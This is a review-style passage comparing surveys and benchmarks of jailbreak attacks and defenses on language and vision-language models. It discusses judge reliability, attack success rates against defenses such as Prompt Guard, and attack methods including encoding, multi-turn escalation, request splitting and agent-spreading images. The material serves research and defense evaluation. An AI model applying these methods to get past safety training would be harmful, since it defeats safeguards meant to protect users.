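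The tests used 50 requests, so one request changes a success rate by two percentage points, and small differences don't mean much. Some defenses appeared to help the attacker. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 64% of requests without a defense and 82% with SmoothLLM. That is a difference of nine requests, and a few gaps of that size could arise by chance among more than 200 pairings of attack and defense.

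The judge can also overstate an attack's success. DeepInception scored 40% against Safe Unlearning and 42% against self-evaluation, but Zhang and colleagues found that the answers were often stories or repetitions of the question, with no precise or harmful information. Both defenses probably worked better than these scores indicate.

Defenses can also harm ordinary users in ways other than over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured the side effects of 11 defenses and found that most types significantly reduced the model's accuracy, particularly on health and law questions.

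### Tests on VLMs

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks and four defenses on six open VLMs, using 200 harmful requests. The defenses were AdaShield, JailGuard, a fine-tuning method called VLGuard, and CIDER, which looks for suspicious similarity between a harmful request and an image. CIDER is essentially prompt detection, another category missing from the survey's VLM list. The study also ran the defended models on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image tasks such as recognition, reading text and mathematics, to measure any loss of usefulness.

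VLM defenses have to deal with harmful requests even when the image is blank. An earlier version of *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also tested undefended models on each harmful request with no image and with a blank one. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average success rate was 29% without an image and 45% with a blank one. The blank image succeeded more often than five of the eight attack variants tested, including several that use carefully computed pixel patterns.

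The mere presence of an image seems to weaken the safety training of some models, so a defense that looks only for harmful text or strange pixels in the image would miss a large part of the problem. This effect is also a reason to replace the image with text, as ECSO does.

### Why success rates from different papers are not comparable

Three of these teams tested RA-LLM against GPTFuzzer on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Xu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 54%, Zhang and colleagues reported 0%, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a later benchmark, reported 8%.

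The gap exists partly because the percentages cover different sets of prompts. Xu and colleagues counted only prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, which makes any defense look worse. Zhang and colleagues counted all of their harmful requests, including those on which the attack would have failed without a defense.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers and found four main kinds of judge: people, lists of refusal phrases, chat models and text classifiers. It also tested 21 automated judges on answers people had already labeled, and on one dataset their accuracy ranged from 42% to 89%. Llama Guard 3, the judge in *AISafetyLab*, missed about half of the harmful answers in that dataset and about a fifth in another.

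Chao and colleagues compared six automated jailbreak judges with the majority verdict of three experts. A list of refusal phrases matched the experts' verdict 56% of the time, and the best judge, a version of Llama 3, matched it 90.7% of the time. The phrase list wrongly counted 64.2% of harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. The original Llama Guard wrongly counted only 9.0% of harmless answers as jailbreaks but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

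If these error rates held in a new experiment where half of the answers were harmful, the measured success rate for the same answers would be about 78% with the phrase list (0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.642), 24% with Llama Guard and 53% with Llama 3.

A poor judge can also make a defense look less effective than it is. If a defense cut the true attack success rate from 50% to 10%, the phrase list would show a drop from 78% to only 67%, because most of the "successes" it still counted would be false alarms. With Llama 3 as the judge, the measured rate would drop from 53% to 20%.

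We can't fix this by applying a standard correction to each judge, because the errors depend on the type of attack. Weng and colleagues scored every VLM attack with both GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and tools for testing models. On average, FigStep scored higher than ImgJP, which uses computed pixel patterns, with GPT-4 as the judge (52% versus 46%) but much lower with the classifier (25% versus 42%).

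Two papers can also use the same name for defenses that behave differently. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains for harmful content. Zhang and colleagues measured its over-refusal rate at 99.6%, which would make it useless in practice. Chao and colleagues found that none of the defenses they tested, including Erase-and-Check, substantially increased refusals of harmless requests. They used different harmless prompts, and their version used Llama Guard as the checker, so either the prompts or the settings could explain the disagreement.

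Researchers still haven't settled on a judge for deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used ones and notes that they use different definitions of success. Chao and colleagues partly address this by publishing the prompts, answers and verdicts behind their results, so anyone who distrusts their judge can score the same answers with another.

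## How JailbreakZoo compares with other jailbreak surveys

Several other surveys cover much of the same research as JailbreakZoo but sort the attacks differently. JailbreakZoo groups attacks by technique, such as using gradients or a genetic algorithm. Other surveys group them by how much access the attacker has, which of the model's abilities the attack exploits, or which part of the system it targets.

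### What the other surveys sort by

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, July 2024) appeared a month after JailbreakZoo and covers only LLMs. It groups attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. White-box attackers use gradients or logits (the scores behind the token probabilities), or fine-tune the model. Black-box attackers put the request into a template, rewrite it, or have another model generate prompts. This grouping suits a company that keeps its weights secret and wants to know what outsiders could try.

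Yi and colleagues don't always apply the principle correctly. They list Liu's AutoDAN as black-box, although it scores candidates by the probability of the target's response. They also list a random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues as gradient-based and white-box, although it uses no gradients and *JailbreakRadar* lists it as black-box. Readers have to check the original paper to learn what access an attack needs.

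Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, ask which ability of the model an attack exploits. They reviewed 129 papers and divided the attacks into four groups:

- **Completion compliance** exploits the model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began.
- **Instruction indirection** uses the model's ability to follow complicated instructions to disguise a request.
- **Generalization glide** relies on languages, ciphers or roles that the model can handle but that its safety training barely covered.
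- **Model manipulation** changes the model's weights, internal activity or decoding settings.

This arrangement helps explain why an attack works on some models and not others. A model can answer an encoded request only if it can decode it. In *JailbreakRadar*'s tests, requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and 2% on the much smaller ChatGLM3. Each model answered 38% of the same requests in plain language, so the gap probably comes more from GPT-4's greater ability to read Base64 than from any difference in caution.

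Lin and colleagues also describe automated attacks as searches with three separate parts: the space to search (whole prompts or only suffixes), the goal, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. This avoids some of the overlap in JailbreakZoo's categories. For example, GPTFuzzer has features of three JailbreakZoo categories, but under this scheme it is a search that starts from templates and uses a language model to alter them.

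*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Xuannan Liu and colleagues, November 2024) organizes attacks and defenses by four levels of a multimodal system: the input, the encoder that turns it into numbers, the generator and the output. It covers models that generate images, so the harmful output may be a picture.

Hong and colleagues published their systematization of prompt security in October 2025, then revised and retitled it in July 2026. The revised version covers 272 studies collected up to May 2026. It has separate taxonomies for attacks, defenses and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit, and each method gets every label that applies. Unlike JailbreakZoo's, its defense taxonomy has a place for detectors that read a model's internal activity.

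*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the survey closest in scope to JailbreakZoo. It uses the same three categories of VLM attack and the same three of VLM defense, and adds newer papers. It also shares some of JailbreakZoo's faults. Its section on LLM attacks names six categories in the introduction but describes seven. Several of the VLM attacks it covers target caption-matching models, which have no refusals to bypass.

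Chen and colleagues also use "prompt-to-image injection" so broadly that the term means very little. They apply it to FigStep, to an attack that poisons a model's training data, and to a way of getting image generators to reproduce copyrighted pictures. They promise to distinguish jailbreaks from hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes without any attacker, but then call jailbreaking "a structural hallucination". The survey is much more useful for its references than for its definitions.

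| Work | Date | Models covered | Attacks sorted by | Method | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakZoo* | June 2024 | LLMs and VLMs | Technique | Review | Learning the early techniques |
| Yi and colleagues | July 2024 | LLMs | Attacker's access | Review | Narrowing attacks by access |
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | November 2024 | Multimodal models, including image generators | Level of the system | Review | Deciding where to put a defense |
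| Lin and colleagues | February 2025 | LLMs, VLMs and applications | Ability exploited | Review | Understanding why attacks work |
| *JailbreakRadar* | July 2025 | LLMs | Whether and how the request changes | Experiments | Comparing measured results |
| Hong and colleagues | October 2025, revised July 2026 | LLMs | Access and mechanism, with several labels allowed | Review and experiments | Finding recent work on text attacks |
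| Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | LLMs and VLMs | Technique | Review | Finding newer VLM papers |

### How distinctive JailbreakZoo was in 2024

Jin and colleagues contrast *JailbreakZoo* with the survey by Lin and colleagues, which was already available as a preprint. They describe that survey's viewpoint as "red-teaming" and their own as jailbreaking. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Lin and colleagues count jailbreaking as one way of doing it. Both surveys discuss GCG, PAIR, GPTFuzzer, DeepInception and the two AutoDANs, so the difference in viewpoint has little effect on what they cover and matters much less than the difference in how they sort the material.

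The two surveys also have similar stated goals. *JailbreakZoo* aims for finer categories, broad coverage and a unified perspective. In the published version of their survey, Lin and colleagues criticize earlier work for coarse categories, limited coverage and the lack of a unifying perspective. Both papers offer, in the same words, "a cohesive narrative of the LLM safety landscape".

Few surveys in mid-2024 covered text and image models together. JailbreakZoo did, as did a survey by Lin and colleagues and *From LLMs to MLLMs*, by Siyuan Wang and colleagues. *From LLMs to MLLMs* appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and then at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. It reviewed attacks, defenses and benchmarks for both kinds of model, and found the research on multimodal jailbreaks much less developed.

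A comparison table by Chen and colleagues marks JailbreakZoo as the only one of nine earlier surveys that covers VLMs, but the table leaves out Lin's and Wang's surveys. It also marks JailbreakZoo as not covering evaluation, although JailbreakZoo has a short section on evaluation for each kind of model.

### Where each scheme puts two test cases

JailbreakZoo classifies an attack that changes only the decoding settings, not the request, as evolutionary, though that label fits poorly. It classifies an attack that uses another model to rewrite the prompt, as PAIR does, as multi-agent.

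*JailbreakRadar* first sorts attacks by whether the attacker modifies the original request. The decoding attack leaves the request unchanged, so the only category left for it is "generation-parameter-based". Lin and colleagues have a category for decoding manipulation, and Hong and colleagues have one for decoding and sampling exploits. Yi and colleagues call the attack logits-based. None of Chen and colleagues' LLM categories fits it.

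The schemes that include the decoding attack differ on how much model access it requires. Yi and colleagues classify it as white-box, and Hong and colleagues as gray-box. Gray-box is more accurate, since an attacker can change the temperature without being able to read the weights.

The second attack, PAIR, is harder to classify. Yi and colleagues put it under "LLM-based generation". *JailbreakRadar* counts gradients as a kind of feedback, so it groups PAIR with GCG as "feedback-based". Lin and colleagues list PAIR twice, once as a search that uses a language model to alter prompts and once under activation manipulation. The second listing looks like a mistake, since PAIR doesn't access the target model's internal activations.

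Hong and colleagues list PAIR as an LLM-generated attack but label TAP, a similar method, as both heuristic search and multi-agent collaboration. Chen and colleagues have an "LLM based" category that would suit PAIR. However, they describe ObscurePrompt, which uses a model such as GPT-4 to rewrite text prompts, both in that category and among the attacks on VLMs.

So only Yi's survey and *JailbreakRadar* give a single answer for both attacks, and even then the answer for a rewriting attack can depend on its details. *JailbreakRadar* uses "fine-tuning-based" for attacks that first train the model that writes the prompts, and it puts the MasterKey attack in that category. Yi's survey uses the same term for attacks that retrain the target model, and it puts MasterKey under LLM-based generation. Anyone combining figures from the two papers could easily confuse these two threats.

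Giving each attack a single label makes attacks easier to count but hides combinations of techniques, so Hong and colleagues allow several labels. A defender who needs to know everything an attack relies on would probably prefer their approach.

### What JailbreakRadar measured

*JailbreakRadar*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, includes a taxonomy but is mainly an experiment. Its first version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, appeared in February 2024, before JailbreakZoo, and tested eight models. The final version tests 17 attacks on nine models. The team wrote or selected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies' policies restrict, and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers.

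The most successful attack was LAA, the random-search method by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which worked 87% of the time on average. The team then tested eight defenses. One of them, the small classifier Prompt Guard, cut LAA's success rate to zero but PAIR's only from 64% to 56%.

The team attributes this to LAA building on a handwritten jailbreak prompt, which makes its prompts similar enough for a classifier to learn to recognize them. PAIR writes more varied and natural prompts. The table shows the combined effect of all eight defenses.

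| Attack | Starts from a known jailbreak prompt | No defense | Prompt Guard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Liu's AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |

DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking parts, ranks sixth of the 17 attacks when no defense is used, but first against all eight defenses. A survey that only describes attacks, or repeats the success rates from their original papers, can't show this change in rank.

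An attack that doesn't start from a known jailbreak prompt can still fail against the defenses. GCG is one such attack, and a perplexity filter alone cut its success rate to 9%.

The results for Prompt Guard conflict with those in the previous section, where Zhang and colleagues found that it stopped every attack, including PAIR. The two teams used different questions and may have used different versions or thresholds of the classifier. The earlier perfect score shouldn't be taken as typical.

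The defense tests in *JailbreakRadar* also don't measure how many harmless requests each defense blocks. One of the eight defenses, Erase-and-Check, refused nearly all harmless prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so a system running all eight might be almost useless.

The attack averages also need care because they can include answers that the models would have given without an attack, which aren't jailbreaks. With no attack, the models answered 42% of the questions. They answered only 3% of those about illegal activities but 86% of those about political activities, even though the companies' policies restrict them.

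Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate for illegal activities rose from 3% to 42%, while the rate for political activities fell from 86% to 70%. The team suggests that models with strong safety training refuse because they recognize jailbreak text. A mild request may therefore succeed more often without a jailbreak.

Hong and colleagues found that an attack can also reduce harmful answers because the model sometimes can't follow the request once the attack has rewritten it. They compared each model's answers to the original and rewritten requests. Models with public weights gave a harmful answer to the original but not to the rewritten version in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for models available only through a service. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect limited ability, as with Base64 on ChatGLM3.

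Hong and colleagues also found that comparisons between categories can depend on a single method. On the models with public weights, attacks that used another LLM to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage, but the result reversed when the researchers left out GPTFuzzer. This is a problem for ranking JailbreakZoo's categories by effectiveness.

### What JailbreakZoo leaves out

JailbreakZoo's categories describe attacks that use one prompt, but an attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. Chen and colleagues include several of these multi-turn attacks in their category for attacks that exploit the model's use of context. One is Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward the forbidden subject. Hong and colleagues give multi-turn attacks their own category and point out that checking one message at a time isn't enough to stop them, since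 each message may look harmless. Their experiments use only single-turn attacks, so they don't measure how large the problem is.

Agents are models that can use tools or act on a user's behalf, and they create risks that a text-based definition of harm doesn't cover. Hong and colleagues note that a defense that checks the model's output can't undo an action the agent has already taken. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called Agent Smith, in which a single altered image jailbreaks one agent and then spreads to others as they interact. A 2025 survey, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, makes agents one of its three main subjects.

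The newer surveys also cover more kinds of media. Xuannan Liu and colleagues cover audio and video as well as text and images, along with systems that can produce several of these. Chen and colleagues mention an attack that hides instructions in images or sound, but they classify it under image perturbation, where a reader looking for audio attacks probably wouldn't find it.

JailbreakZoo's age explains only some of these gaps. Lin and colleagues had already reviewed work on agents from early 2024, including an attack that made popular multi-agent systems behave dangerously more than 40% of the time. Another early omission is fine-tuning the target model, for which JailbreakZoo has no attack category. Yi and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples for an hour on one graphics processor made models much easier to jailbreak.

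### Paper lists and runnable attacks

Surveys of the field go out of date quickly. Lin and colleagues counted 57 papers on red teaming generative models published in February 2024, up from four a year earlier. *JailbreakRadar* cites online lists showing more than 200 jailbreak attacks by 2025.

Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs is better known than JailbreakZoo's own list, with about 1,400 GitHub stars according to Context Awesome. SourcePulse reports that it has separate headings for multi-turn and multimodal attacks and includes code and datasets as well as papers. That makes it a good place to look for recent work, although stars don't measure how carefully the entries were chosen. Lin and colleagues also have a list, but Ecosyste.ms' *openredteaming* record shows that it was last updated in November 2024.

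A list helps researchers find attacks, but comparing attacks requires running them under the same conditions. Jin and colleagues call for standardized benchmarks in *JailbreakZoo*, and Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) partly meet this need in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code and used it to reproduce 30 published attacks, 24 of which date from July 2024 or later, after JailbreakZoo's newest references.

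The system uses three AI agents. One reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends back corrections. The system then runs the attack under the original paper's conditions and compares the success rates. Producing the code took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average makes the match look closer than it is because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rates to 20 above. The procedure also favors high results because the system tries again when a reproduction falls more than 10 points short, but not when it overshoots.

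Fang and colleagues also built two versions of each of five attacks, one from the paper alone and one using the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Small choices that a paper doesn't mention can therefore greatly affect the results, and a survey's short summary will omit even more of them.

*Jailbreak Foundry* then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same harmful requests and the same judge. According to its summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, a model "may look safe against some attacks while still failing badly against others". The average success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. DeepInception and TAP, both from 2023, never succeeded. The average on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, was only 9%, but one attack worked 82% of the time.

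Fang and colleagues classify each attack twice, by how the attacker searches for a prompt and by how the prompt disguises the request. PAIR, for example, uses the target's answers to guide its search and puts the request in a misleading context. This scheme removes much of the overlap in JailbreakZoo's categories, though an attack that changes only the decoding settings still fits no category.

The best search method depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learned from the target's answers succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 45.0% for those that generated several prompts and kept the best. On GPT-5.1, the second group did better, succeeding 50.9% of the time against 26.8% for the first.

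*Jailbreak Foundry* is best used for comparing models on the same attacks. It is less reliable for ranking the attacks, because each one runs with the settings from its own paper and some get more attempts than others. It also doesn't yet cover white-box attacks, VLMs or defenses, so there is still no shared test of this kind for much of what JailbreakZoo surveys.
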